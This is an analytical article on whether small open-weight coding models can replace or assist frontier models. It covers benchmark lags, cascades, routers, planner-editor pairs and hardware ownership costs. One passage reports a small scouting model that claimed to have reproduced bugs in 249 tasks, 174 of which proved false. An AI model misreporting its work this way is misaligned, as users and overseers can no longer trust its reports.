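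Benchmark rankings don't always match performance on real coding work. According to Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026), Inkling 2 Mini beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks. But the first independent test on real work ranked it lower, because it read the code and then didn't edit any files. Raschka tested three small models on five questions about which tool an agent should use next. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B got three right. North Mini Code, which he considered the best alternative of that size, got one, and the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B got none. Five questions are far too few to rank models, but the mistakes are typical of agent failures. All three models asked the user for clarification when they should have opened a file.

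Small open models also face strong competition from the cheapest closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives Inkling 2 Mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B 20 points each on its general index, and GPT-6 Luna 28. Luna cost $0.15 per task, compared with $0.59 for a hosted Inkling 2 Mini and $3.53 for a hosted Qwen3.8-27B. Running Qwen at home would avoid the hosted price, but its score would still be lower than Luna's.

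### The lag in months

Epoch AI's latest estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. The index combines many benchmarks, so it isn't specific to coding. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months.

For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This is a generous test. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months.

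More recent estimates of the lag in particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months in cybersecurity and a September estimate of about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. GLM-5.3, the top open model in the cybersecurity comparison, is far too large to run on a personal computer.

The most recent figure on that list for models that fit on one gaming card is from August 2025, when Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 12 months. The 2026 index scores allow a rough update. The hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the best small model in Zhou and colleagues' survey, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind. It was also about 12 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading model that month. The small model's score is uncertain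 by several points, and Epoch AI's more lenient test would give a shorter lag.

The lag in everyday programming may be longer than these estimates, because developers can tune their models to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI warns that small open models are especially likely to be tuned this way. Closed labs also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, and those don't count towards the frontier. A lag of about a year seems a reasonable guess for a small model working on unfamiliar code.

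### Why small models keep improving

Qwen3.8-27B came out four months after Qwen3.6-27B and has the same number of parameters, but it resolved three times as many DeepSWE tasks. Most of that gain probably comes from better training, since the two models have matching layouts in their published specifications.

Small models have improved partly through distillation, which means training them on the outputs of larger models. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on text generated by its much larger R1. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled model scored 41 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 26 for Alibaba's own version. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training its first model. Distillation also helps explain why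 the lag persists, because the larger model has to exist first.

Reinforcement learning with test feedback can improve a model without a stronger one to copy. The model attempts a programming task many times, software tests each attempt, and training makes the outputs that led to a pass more likely. Programming suits this method because tests can check an answer automatically. Cognition made SWE-2 Flash by giving Inkling-Small an extra stage of training followed by reinforcement learning. Together, these raised the model's score from 17.4% to 60.1% on DeepSWE and from 0.9% to 20.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Inkling-Small isn't small by the definition used here, but the comparison shows how much training can improve a model without changing its size.

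Developers also train models on more text per parameter. According to Epoch AI, the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. Recent models used 20 times as much data per parameter as Chinchilla, a well-known 2022 study, recommended. Chinchilla's recommendation gives the best model for a fixed training budget. Developers who exceed it spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run.

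Sparse designs mainly improve speed. By Alibaba's figures, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly below the dense 27-billion-parameter model, even though it takes up more memory. Inkling 2 Mini also uses looping, which runs 12 of its 24 layers three times for every token to get more computation from the same parameters. Artificial Analysis counts 5.4 billion active parameters with the repeats and 3.1 billion without.

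Chai (December 2026), in *SWE-PreTrain*, trained tiny models from scratch using only recordings of coding agents at work. A model with 22.8 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Qwen3.8-27B, solved 3 of 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One with 905 million solved 34, or 37%. Both model sizes exclude the parameters that represent the vocabulary. The 91 tasks are a subset of the benchmark, so the result isn't directly comparable with GLM-4.7-Flash's 43%, but it suggests that many routine fixes need little general knowledge.

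### What may limit them

A small model can store fewer facts because it has fewer parameters. Qwen3.8-27B scored 30.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions from many fields, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40.0%. The Decoder reports that Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small beat the original Inkling, which is more than three times its size, on several coding and reasoning tests, but trailed it on factual knowledge and agent tasks. In programming, gaps in factual knowledge would probably matter most with an unusual library or an old file format. An agent can look up documentation, but only if the model starts a search, and searching takes extra rounds.

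Long tasks are difficult for a different reason. If a model makes a fatal mistake in a share e of its steps, its chance of completing n steps is:

chance of success = (1 − e)^n

With a 1% error rate per step, the model gets through 10 steps 90% of the time and 50 steps 61% of the time. With a 2% error rate, these fall to 82% and 36%. A small difference in error rate therefore matters much more in a long session than in a short test. The formula is too pessimistic because real agents can notice a failed test and correct their mistakes, but it would produce the kind of widening gap that Zhou and colleagues found. Hard tasks may also need reasoning that the small model can't do in any number of steps.

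Even very large open models become less reliable on longer tasks. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* cites results for Kimi K2 from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Kimi K2 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 58 minutes, and an 80% chance on tasks that take 15 minutes. The commenter says this was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nine months older.

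Quantisation can lower scores further. At 4 bits, Qwen3-14B lost 5.5 points on graduate-level questions. A slightly higher error rate per step could matter more in a long agent session than on single questions. The loss for Qwen3.6-27B is hard to estimate because the community version that scored 67.0% also had different training and no reasoning. Anyone planning to run a model at 4 bits should look for coding results at 4 bits or test it on a few of their own past bugs.

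### Jobs that suit a small model

*Small Language Models Are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the calls an agent makes are repetitive and narrow, so small specialised models could handle them. According to Zhou and colleagues, the paper reports that some models with 2 to 9 billion parameters rival far larger ones at generating code, following instructions and calling tools. It also estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion.

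The poor results on hard tasks are consistent with this, because Belcak and colleagues are writing about individual calls, while in the GLM comparison the small model had to make every call in the session. Most calls might be easy, such as searching for a function or running the tests, and the task could still fail because of one bad decision about how to fix the bug. A small model could therefore be good enough for 90% of an agent's calls and still complete few difficult tasks by itself.

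Turning that 90% into a saving is harder. Something has to decide which calls are easy, and switching models partway through a session loses the cache, because one model can't use another's keys and values. The example request from late in a coding session costs 7.9 cents with Claude Fable 5.2 when the cache is available. Sending it to Claude Haiku 5.5 without a cache would cost about 12 cents, even though Haiku's input price is a sixteenth of Fable's. Small models make more sense for calls that need only a short prompt of their own, such as summarising a test log or writing a commit message.

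The estimate of 10 to 30 times is also less relevant to current models because it compares a small model with dense large ones, and many large models are now sparse. GLM-5.3-Flash has 18 billion active parameters and GLM-5.2 has about 40 billion, so a dense 7-billion-parameter model does only about three to six times less arithmetic per token, though it still needs far less memory.

Small models are probably best suited to autocomplete. The model generates only a line or two in one call, so errors have little chance to build up. The programmer sees each suggestion at once and can ignore a bad one, and speed matters more than a slight gain in quality. In tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, even a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, small enough for an ordinary laptop, filled most of the gaps in short Python programs. Models this small are much less useful as agents. Raschka found that those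 needing less than about 8 GB of memory generally made poor local coding agents, and would use Gemma 4 E2B only for very narrow or tightly constrained tasks.

Models of around 30 billion parameters can take on more, especially with an experienced programmer watching. Another commenter on *How far behind are open models?* has access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B, and sometimes chooses Qwen for boring work. Qwen needs close supervision, which the commenter sees as an advantage when they want to keep understanding their own code.

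## Using a small model first and a large one when it fails

A programmer can divide tasks between a small model and a large one by using a cascade or a router. A cascade gives each task to the small model first and starts the large one only if that attempt fails, so the programmer also pays for the failed attempts. A router chooses a model before any work begins by predicting how difficult the task will be, and it wastes money when the prediction is wrong. FrugalGPT (2023) and RouteLLM (2024) were early versions of these ideas, designed for single questions.

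### When a cascade saves money

Suppose an attempt by the small model costs s, checking the result costs v, and an attempt by the large model costs L. The small model succeeds with probability p. Every task incurs the cost of the small attempt and the check, and a share 1 − p also incurs the cost of the large model:

average cost of the cascade = s + v + (1 − p)L

This is less than L, the cost of going straight to the large model, when:

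s + v < pL

In a hypothetical example, the small model's attempt costs $0.20, checking it costs $0.05, and the large model's attempt costs $2. Trying the small model first then saves money if it solves more than 12.5% of tasks. If it solves 43%, the average cost per task falls from $2 to $1.39, or by 30%.

That estimate is too optimistic because small models mostly solve easy tasks, on which the large model would also have cost less than average. The L in pL should therefore be the large model's average cost on the tasks that the small model can solve. The formula also assumes that the check is always right.

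### A simulated cascade on SWE-bench Verified

Zhou and colleagues simulated a cascade from recorded runs of GLM-4.7-Flash, the small model, and GLM-4.7, the large one. They had complete recordings from both models for 466 of the 500 tasks. When the small model's code failed the tests or its time ran out, they added the cost of a full run by the large model, starting from the original code. They measured cost in GPU-hours, running time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

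They also simulated a router that used each task's official difficulty label to send hard tasks straight to the large model and all others to the small one, again with the large model as a fallback. The table shows the cascade with a two-hour limit on the small model, the setting that saved the most.

| | Large model only | Cascade | Router with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours, all tasks | 2,585 | 2,160 (16.4% less) | 2,122 (17.9% less) |
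| GPU-hours, easy tasks | 821 | 546 (33.5% less) | n/a |
| Tasks resolved | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| Average time per task | 41.6 minutes | 84.5 minutes | n/a |

On medium and hard tasks together, the cascade saved only 8.5%.

The cascade saved only 16.4%, although the small model solved about 43% of the tasks. The totals roughly explain the gap. They imply that the large model ran on eight GPUs. If the small model ran on one, its attempts took 57 minutes on average and used about 440 GPU-hours, or 17% of what the large model needed for all the tasks. The tasks the small model solved were easier than average, so they accounted for only about 33% of the large model's GPU-hours. The cascade avoided that 33% but added 17% for the small model's attempts, which leaves a saving of about 16%.

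The cascade saved 0.9 GPU-hours per task, worth about $1.80 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, but added 43 minutes. That might be a good trade for jobs that run overnight, but not for a programmer waiting for the result. With a 30-minute limit on the small model, the average time was still 65.5 minutes.

Zhou and colleagues charged each task as if it had the GPUs to itself, although up to 30 tasks ran at once, so the real dollar saving per task was much smaller. The percentage saving is uncertain, because it holds only if sharing reduces both models' costs equally. If sharing cut the large model's cost per task by twice as much as the small model's, the saving would disappear. This is possible because eight GPUs have much more room than one for the caches of simultaneous conversations. A company that owns its hardware also saves money only if it can use the freed GPU-hours for something else.

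### Without the benchmark's tests

The simulation called the large model when the small model's fix failed the benchmark's own tests. A programmer with a new bug doesn't have tests that define the correct fix. The project's existing tests passed while the bug was there, so they may also pass with a bad fix.

The tests also help explain why the cascade resolved more tasks than the large model alone (73.4% compared with 71.2%, a difference of about ten tasks). In this simulation, the cascade resolves any task that either model can solve, so it could not have scored lower. A fairer comparison would give the large model a second attempt at every task it failed. Zhou and colleagues found cases in which the large model overcomplicated a fix and the small one made a simple change that worked. But each model ran only once per task, and the researchers say the increase may be partly due to chance.

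In *Escalate on Failure*, Hudes (2026) shows how much a model can achieve with repeated attempts when tests are available. He ran an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on his own workstation and gave it 225 exercises from the Aider Polyglot benchmark. After each failure, the model received the test output and tried again. It solved 205 exercises with up to ten quick attempts, 196 of them within the first three. With four quick attempts followed by up to four in which it reasoned at length, it solved 215 to 217. When a different model made the last two attempts, the total was 219, within the range Hudes got using one model with other schedules of attempts.

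Someone with one graphics card can therefore get much of the benefit of a cascade by turning on reasoning after a few failures, although every such schedule made the whole benchmark take longer in these tests. Chance also affected the results considerably. Nine exercises changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse between two runs with identical settings.

If the check sometimes accepts wrong code, the cascade loses accuracy. Let m be the share of the small model's failures that the check misses. These failures never reach the large model. In the simulation, the small model solved about 43% of tasks and the large model added about 30 percentage points. If the missed failures are a random sample, then:

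share of tasks solved = 43% + (1 − m) × 30.4%

If the check misses 20% of the small model's failures (m = 20%), the cascade solves 67% of tasks, four percentage points less than the large model alone. The cascade matches the large model only if the check misses no more than about 7% of those failures.

A bad check also makes a cascade look cheaper, because fewer tasks reach the large model. Suppose a small attempt costs $0.20, a large one costs $2 and checking is free. With m at 20%, the cascade accepts 54% of the small model's answers and saves $0.89 per task. But in about 6% of all tasks, it accepts wrong code when the large model would have got the task right. The cascade loses money if finding and repairing each of these errors costs more than about $15, which is 15 minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour.

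Models' judgement is a poor substitute for tests. In *Scrouting*, a model with 7 billion parameters explored the code before a larger model tried to fix the bug. The smaller model reported that it had reproduced the bug in 249 of 266 tasks. When the researchers reran its commands, they confirmed 50 of these claims and found 174 to be false.

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) tested AutoMix, a cascade in which the cheap model checks its own answers. The test paired Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. AutoMix solved 52% of the tasks for $59.68, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved 62% for $45.90.

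### Predicting difficulty in advance

The router with true difficulty labels saved only 1.5 percentage points more than the cascade. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a simple cascade is the better default. That is reasonable advice for similar work, but their comparison doesn't show how much a router could save, because their router differed from the cascade only on the 38 hard tasks out of 466. On those, it skipped the small model and saved an average of one GPU-hour per task.

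The difficulty labels are also only human estimates. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that how hard a maths problem is for a model differs from how hard it is for humans, and better predicts whether the model will solve it. A router that correctly identified every task the small model could solve would have saved at least 26% in the simulation, assuming the small model's successful runs were no longer than its average run.

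Real routers fall far short of this. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Router*, point out that similar bug reports can describe either a small local mistake or a problem that spans many modules. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (2026) distinguishes grading a session afterwards, when the full record is available, from predicting its difficulty from the opening prompt. It suggests using other clues, such as the size of the codebase, error logs and how hard the same developer's similar tasks were.

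Asking a language model to choose which model should handle each task doesn't solve the problem. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) tested eight models as routers for coding tasks, and all of them did worse than a simple baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 was the worst router, even though it was the best of the eight at coding.

A useful router must at least do better than sending tasks to the two models at random. When Sowietzki and colleagues reran RouteLLM with the Gemini models, it solved 30% of the tasks for $25.03. By their figures for the two models alone, a random mix would have solved 30% for about $21. FrugalGPT was also slightly worse than a random mix.

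Routers also can't improve accuracy much if the strongest model solves nearly everything that the others do. *Scrouting* found that, in published results from three benchmarks, the strongest model also solved between 77% and 94% of the tasks a weaker model solved. None of the routers it tested beat always using the strongest model by more than chance. Its own router sent 263 of 266 tasks to Kimi K2.5, the cheapest model available, and solved 159 of the 266. Sending every task to Kimi, with the same notes from the small scouting model, solved the same number.

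Son and colleagues combine the two approaches by running the cheap model for three rounds, then using a second small model to predict from the record so far whether the attempt will succeed. If success looks unlikely, the expensive model starts again from the bug report. Their efficiency score is 0 for a router no better than a random mix of the two models and 1 for one that matches the expensive model's accuracy at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the expensive one, their router scored 0.78, compared with 0.63 for a version given only the bug report.

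Son and colleagues have the expensive model start again without the cheap model's reasoning, because that reasoning can lead it into the same mistakes. Hudes also got slightly better results when the model began its reasoning attempts in a fresh conversation.

### Splitting a task between two models

An agent can use both models within the same session instead of giving a whole task to one, but prompt caching limits how much this saves. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) shows that handing the whole conversation to a cheaper model for one round saves money only if that model's input price is below the strong model's price for cached input. GPT-6 Luna meets this condition when paired with GPT-6.2 Astra, because its input costs $0.10 per million tokens and Astra's cached input costs $0.40. Claude Haiku 5.5 does not meet it when paired with Claude Fable 5.2 in long conversations, as in the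 earlier example. *TurnCost* also found that three recent studies of routers left caching out of their costs, so the savings they report may not appear on a real bill.

A common way to divide the work is to have a strong model plan the change and a cheap one edit the code. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder-30B as the editor.

| Source of the plan | Tasks resolved |
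|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

Having the small model write its own plan first produced more than a third of the gain that came from giving it Sonnet's plan. Sonnet's plans worked better than Opus's, although Opus is the more capable model. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's plans may have been more explicit and so easier for a small model to follow.

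They don't report costs, so the saving is impossible to judge. The planner could spend up to 500 rounds exploring the code, five times as many as the editor had for the whole fix, so it may have done most of the expensive reading. Sowietzki and colleagues tried much cheaper planning, with the strong model giving advice only once, at the start. This raised the cheap model's success rate only from 18% to 24%.

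Pairing a strong planner with a cheap editor can also cost more than using the strong model alone. *Who Plans, Who Edits?* (2026) tested pairs of models on repairing chip layouts, which is quite different from ordinary programming. Pairs with a strong planner and a cheap editor succeeded in 26 of 34 runs, compared with 9 of 22 when the roles were swapped, but the strong models succeeded every time when working alone. When Claude Opus or Fable planned and Haiku edited, each successful repair cost more than with the planner alone, because Haiku wrote long replies and often failed.

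Another option is to run the task on a cheap model that can call a stronger one for advice. Anthropic sells this as a feature that pairs Sonnet or Haiku with Opus (*The advisor strategy*, 2026). In Anthropic's own results, reported by daily.dev, an Opus advisor raised Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Multilingual by 2.7 percentage points and lowered the cost per task by 11.9%. Since the calls to Opus cost extra, the advice must have reduced the amount of work Sonnet did.

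The timing of the advice matters a lot. In the Gemini tests, Sowietzki and colleagues compared several rules for when to consult the stronger model.

| When the cheap model gets advice | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| When the agent decides to ask | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| At random points | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| At the start, at the end and when stuck | 41.3% | $21.50 |
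| When a trained controller decides | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| The strong model does all the work | 62.0% | $45.90 |

When the agent chose when to ask for advice, it asked less than once every two tasks, and usually late. The trained controller asked almost three times per task, most often just before the agent submitted its work. That timing fits the cheap model's main weakness, since 86% of its failures when working alone came from not checking its work properly. With the controller, the most common remaining problem was that the cheap model ignored the advice.

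### A large model with small helpers

*Delegent* reverses the roles by having the frontier model lead the task and edit the code, while a small model searches the code, runs tests and sends back short reports. The table shows results with GPT-6.1 Sol as the leader and Qwen3.8-27B as the helper, including the cost of both models at hosted prices.

| Benchmark | Solved by Sol alone | Solved with helpers | Cost per task, Sol alone | Cost per task, with helpers |
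|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $0.24 | $0.14 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 63 of 75 | 63 of 75 | $0.62 | $0.27 |
| DeepSWE | 29 of 50 | 29 of 50 | $2.11 | $0.81 |

On DeepSWE, a cascade with the same two models would have saved far less than using Qwen3.8-27B as a helper, which cut the total cost by 62%. Working alone in this set-up, Qwen solved only 5 of 30 tasks, so a cascade would have avoided the cost of the large model on about one task in six. A helper saves more because nearly every task involves some searching and testing that a small model can do. Even a model with 2 billion parameters, which solved none of the 30 tasks alone, was about as good a helper as Qwen.

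Much of the saving came from a short instruction for Sol to hand over searching and testing, make the edits itself and take as few steps as possible. With that instruction and no small model, Sol's cost on DeepSWE fell by 40%. Replacing the helpers with Qwen brought the reduction in Sol's charges to 67%. The instruction also improved accuracy with the smallest helper, a 2-billion-parameter model, from 22 tasks solved to 30.

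The benefit depends on how the frontier model works. Claude Opus 5.5 plans more before acting and takes fewer steps, and small helpers reduced its cost by only 31%. The benefit is also smaller on short tasks. When Sol needed fewer than 25 calls by itself, the helpers increased its cost on 11% of tasks. They also raised the median time on DeepSWE from 25 minutes to 38.

Some commercial tools already choose models automatically. Claude Code sends minor jobs to Haiku by default, and Thangarajah and colleagues note that it may also use lighter models for subtasks such as retrieving files. In their planning test, leaving this automatic choice on did not reduce the success rate. But when *Delegent* tested Sol in unmodified Claude Code, the helper agents also ran on Sol and accounted for 53% of the cost. Programmers who pay by the token therefore have reason to check which model the helpers use.

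## When owning hardware is cheaper than paying a provider

Someone who buys a machine to run a model pays most of the cost on the first day, while someone who rents a model pays as they go. The total cost of ownership puts the two on the same footing. It covers everything a deployment costs over its life: the hardware minus its resale value, electricity, upkeep, and the working time of the people who use it. The payback period is how long it takes for the provider bills that the owner avoids to add up to the price of the machine:

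payback period in months = purchase price ÷ (monthly provider bill avoided − monthly running cost)

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) calculates the break-even time, when the cumulative cost of owning hardware equals that of paying a provider.

Hardware pays for itself only if it replaces something the owner would otherwise have bought. Cost per token doesn't measure this. A card that runs all night on unnecessary work has a very low cost per token but saves the owner no money.

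### One programmer with one graphics card

Suppose a programmer runs 200 agent sessions a month, or about ten per working day. Each is the 50-round session described earlier, in which the model receives 4.7 million input tokens, nearly all from the cache, and generates 25,000. The programmer is considering buying an RTX 5090 to run Qwen3.8-27B. The model file takes 18 GB and the conversation's cache grows to about 11 GB by the last round, so together they fit on this 32 GB card but not on a 24 GB one.

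The cheapest RTX 5090 at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599 in mid-November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*, though the card had once sold for under $2,000. At 50 tokens per second, it generates a session's output in just over eight minutes. If processing the new input takes another two minutes, 200 sessions use the card for about 33 hours a month, close to the 5% utilisation in earlier examples. Electricity costs about $2 a month, and the programmer already has a computer to put the card in.

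The table uses list prices from late 2026. Subscription fees come from EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*, and prices for the hosted Qwen model come from OpenRouter's *Qwen* page, which compares 23 companies offering the model.

| What the card would replace | Cost per session | Monthly bill | Payback, card at $6,599 | Payback, card at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
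| Claude Fable 5.2, metered | $3.57 | $714 | 9 months | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5, metered | $2.24 | $447 | 15 months | 4.5 months |
| Claude Ultra subscription | n/a | $200 | 2.8 years | 10 months |
| Claude Max subscription | n/a | $100 | 5.6 years | 20 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B from a fast host | $0.50 | $100 | 5.6 years | 20 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B from a cheaper host | $0.15 | $31 | 19 years | 5.8 years |
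| GPT-6 Luna, metered | $0.08 | $16 | 41 years | 12 years |

The first two rows, which favor buying the card, assume that Qwen does the work as well as Claude. OpenRouter lists a Vals AI score of 86% for Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench, and Vals AI measured 97% for Claude Opus 5. If those rates held for this programmer, Qwen would fail in 22 more sessions a month than Claude. At 15 minutes each and $60 an hour, those failures would cost $330 a month. The saving against metered Opus 5.5 would fall from $445 a month to $115, and the payback period would rise from 15 months to almost five years. The card would never pay for itself against either subscription.

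A hosted copy of the same model gives almost the same quality as the card, though the host may store the parameters at higher precision. The 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B on Hugging Face is 28.9 GB, which leaves hardly any room for a conversation on a 32 GB card. Compared with using a hosted copy, owning the card is a poor investment at November's price. Both hosts in the table also generate text faster than the card, at 127 and 72 tokens per second.

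A buyer can still overpay for a hosted model. At OpenRouter's list prices, the same session with this small model costs from 6 cents to $4.67, depending on the host. The most expensive host is by far the fastest, at 508 tokens per second, but it gives no discount on cached input, so a session there costs more than one with Claude Fable 5.2. Another host lists no cached price, and a session there costs about as much as one with Opus 5.5. Compared with using that host, the card would pay for itself in little more than a year.

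The subscription rows depend on whether the plan's limits allow 200 sessions a month, and Anthropic changed those limits in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) describes a 50% increase that ended on 19 August, and Saini's *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (2026) reports a permanent 25% increase from 14 September. If both percentages refer to the same standard limit, subscribers paid the same fee in the autumn for a weekly limit 17% lower than in the summer.

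### Hours of use and resale value

Owning compares better with renting when the hardware is used more heavily or resells for more. The next table shows how many sessions per working day it would take for three years of ownership to cost the same as renting Qwen3.8-27B from each of the two hosts.

| Resale value after three years | Hardware cost per month | To match the fast host | To match the cheaper host |
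|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $183 | 18 sessions a day | 61 sessions a day |
| $2,000 | $128 | 12 | 43 |
| $3,300 | $92 | 9 | 31 |
| $5,000 | $44 | 4 | 15 |

The card would take about ten hours to run 61 sessions. A programmer who leaves agents working unattended could run that many, but someone who reads every change could not.

The resale value matters as much as the amount of use, and nobody can know it in advance. The cheapest RTX 5090 cost $5,000 in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, and about a third more two months later. By 30 November prices were falling again, and Schilling asked in *GeForce RTX 5090* how far they would fall. If they return to $2,000 by the time the programmer in the example sells the card, the programmer would need at least 12 sessions every working day to match the fast host on cost.

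If someone bought the card years ago for $2,000 and could sell it today for $5,000, keeping it to run a model costs them electricity plus any drop from that $5,000 in resale value while they own it. Owning makes more sense for someone who would keep the card anyway for games or video work, because running the coding model then adds only the cost of electricity.

Break-even points stated in tokens per day can mislead people who use agents. Knoop and Holtmann calculate that an RTX 5090 takes 8,772 days (24 years) to pay for itself at one million tokens a day, which implies under ten months at 30 million. The programmer in the example uses 31 million a day, but nearly all of those tokens come from the cache. Hosts sell cached tokens for as little as a few cents per million, so avoiding that charge saves very little. Knoop and Holtmann's calculation is also for short requests, and cards were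 much cheaper when they made it.

Company servers also need a steady stream of requests to save money. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) finds that hosting Mixtral, an older open model, becomes cheaper than paying for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 only above about 1.5 to 2 requests per second. The example programmer's agent makes about one request a minute during working hours. The study compares self-hosting with the providers' output prices and leaves out caching discounts, so the threshold is probably higher for coding agents.

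### Four weeks with Claude and four with GLM

Peng and colleagues at Pegatron provide the most detailed comparison of renting and owning in real work. One developer, the paper's first author, worked on the company's internal AI platform, a production codebase of 12 packages written mainly in Python and TypeScript. From 11 May to 7 June 2026 he used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and later 4.8, billed by the token. For the next 28 days he used the open-source agent OpenCode with GLM-5.1 and later GLM-5.2, which ran at 4-bit precision on company hardware.

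The Claude bill was $8,785. Cache reads made up $7,601 of it, even though caching had cut the total by almost 90%. The smallest set of hardware that can run GLM is four Nvidia B200 GPUs, which the researchers valued at $16 an hour in total. Reserving those GPUs around the clock for 28 days would cost $10,752. Charging the developer for only the 160 hours in a standard working month would reduce the cost to $2,560.

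Claude was cheaper per token, at $0.57 per million compared with $2.83 for the shared hardware, but its bill was higher because it processed 16.9 times as many tokens. The average request contained about 480,000 tokens, three times as many as a typical request in Vartziotis and colleagues' records of another engineer's work with Claude Code. If the cached prompts had been as long as that engineer's, the same number of requests would have cost about $3,600. A good part of the bill therefore came from very long conversations, which the developer could have avoided.

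The two periods produced similar amounts of code, about 76,000 added lines with Claude and 80,000 with GLM. To measure quality, the researchers counted commits (saved sets of changes) whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "bug". These made up 45.9% of commits with Claude (113 of 246) and 74.9% with GLM (275 of 367). The difference appeared in changes of every size. Repairs of type and syntax errors rose from 2 with Claude to 20 with GLM, and repairs of misused libraries and interfaces rose from 3 to 29.

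The total-cost comparison adds 15 minutes of developer time per repair, at $35 an hour, a typical cost for a senior engineer in Taiwan. It also adds $893 for power, support staff and space.

| | Claude | GLM, shared hardware | GLM, dedicated hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| API or hardware charge | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, staff and space | n/a | $893 | $893 |
| Repair time | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
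| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |
| Compared with Claude | | 40.1% less | 43.8% more |

Peng and colleagues varied the wage, the GPU price and the time per repair. In every case, shared hardware was 9% to 56% cheaper than Claude, and dedicated hardware was more expensive.

### How much the saving depends on prices and sharing

Shared hardware was no longer cheaper than Claude after the year's price cuts. Peng and colleagues calculate that a discount of about 45% on the Claude bill would have cancelled the saving. At Opus 5.5 prices, the same tokens would cost $3,988, or 55% less, mainly because cached input is much cheaper. The Claude total would then be $4,977, and the shared hardware would cost 18% more than Claude if GPU prices stayed the same. This assumes that Opus 5.5 would use as many tokens and need as many repairs as the older models.

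The study also lists the price of renting GLM-5.2 from a host, which is $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the developer's GLM tokens would have cost $1,283 even with no discount for cached input, half the charge for running the same model on shared hardware. If the host charged a tenth of the input price for cached tokens, the total would have been about $300. By this measure, the saving in the study came from using GLM in place of Claude, and running GLM on company hardware cost more than renting it.

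The hardware cost depends entirely on the 160 hours billed, which is a convention. The agents sometimes worked through the night, so the developer might fairly have been charged for more. At about 405 hours, shared hardware would no longer have been cheaper than a provider. But the model generated only 5.1 million tokens in the whole period. At the observed 185 tokens per second, that takes less than eight hours, which left plenty of GPU time for other users.

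The number of developers sharing the hardware is therefore a better guide than hours. If each developer worked like the one in the study and they split the cost of the GPUs and power, two would have been enough to make owning the hardware cheaper than paying for Claude at mid-2026 prices. At Opus 5.5 prices, it would take five. A large programming team could easily reach that number, as long as the GPUs had enough memory for everyone's conversations.

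### What the developer's time is worth

GLM saves money overall only if the saving on computing is larger than the cost of the extra hours it takes:

computing saving > hourly cost of the developer × extra hours

Shared hardware saved $6,225 before running costs. At $60 an hour, that pays for about 104 hours of work, or 38 minutes for each of the 162 additional repairs. After $893 in running costs, the saving pays for 89 hours, or 33 minutes per repair. Peng and colleagues based their estimate of 15 minutes per repair on the typical gap between a repair and the commit before it, which was 14.1 minutes with Claude and 13.2 with GLM. The estimate leaves out the time other people spend finding or reporting a bug and any delay to the project.

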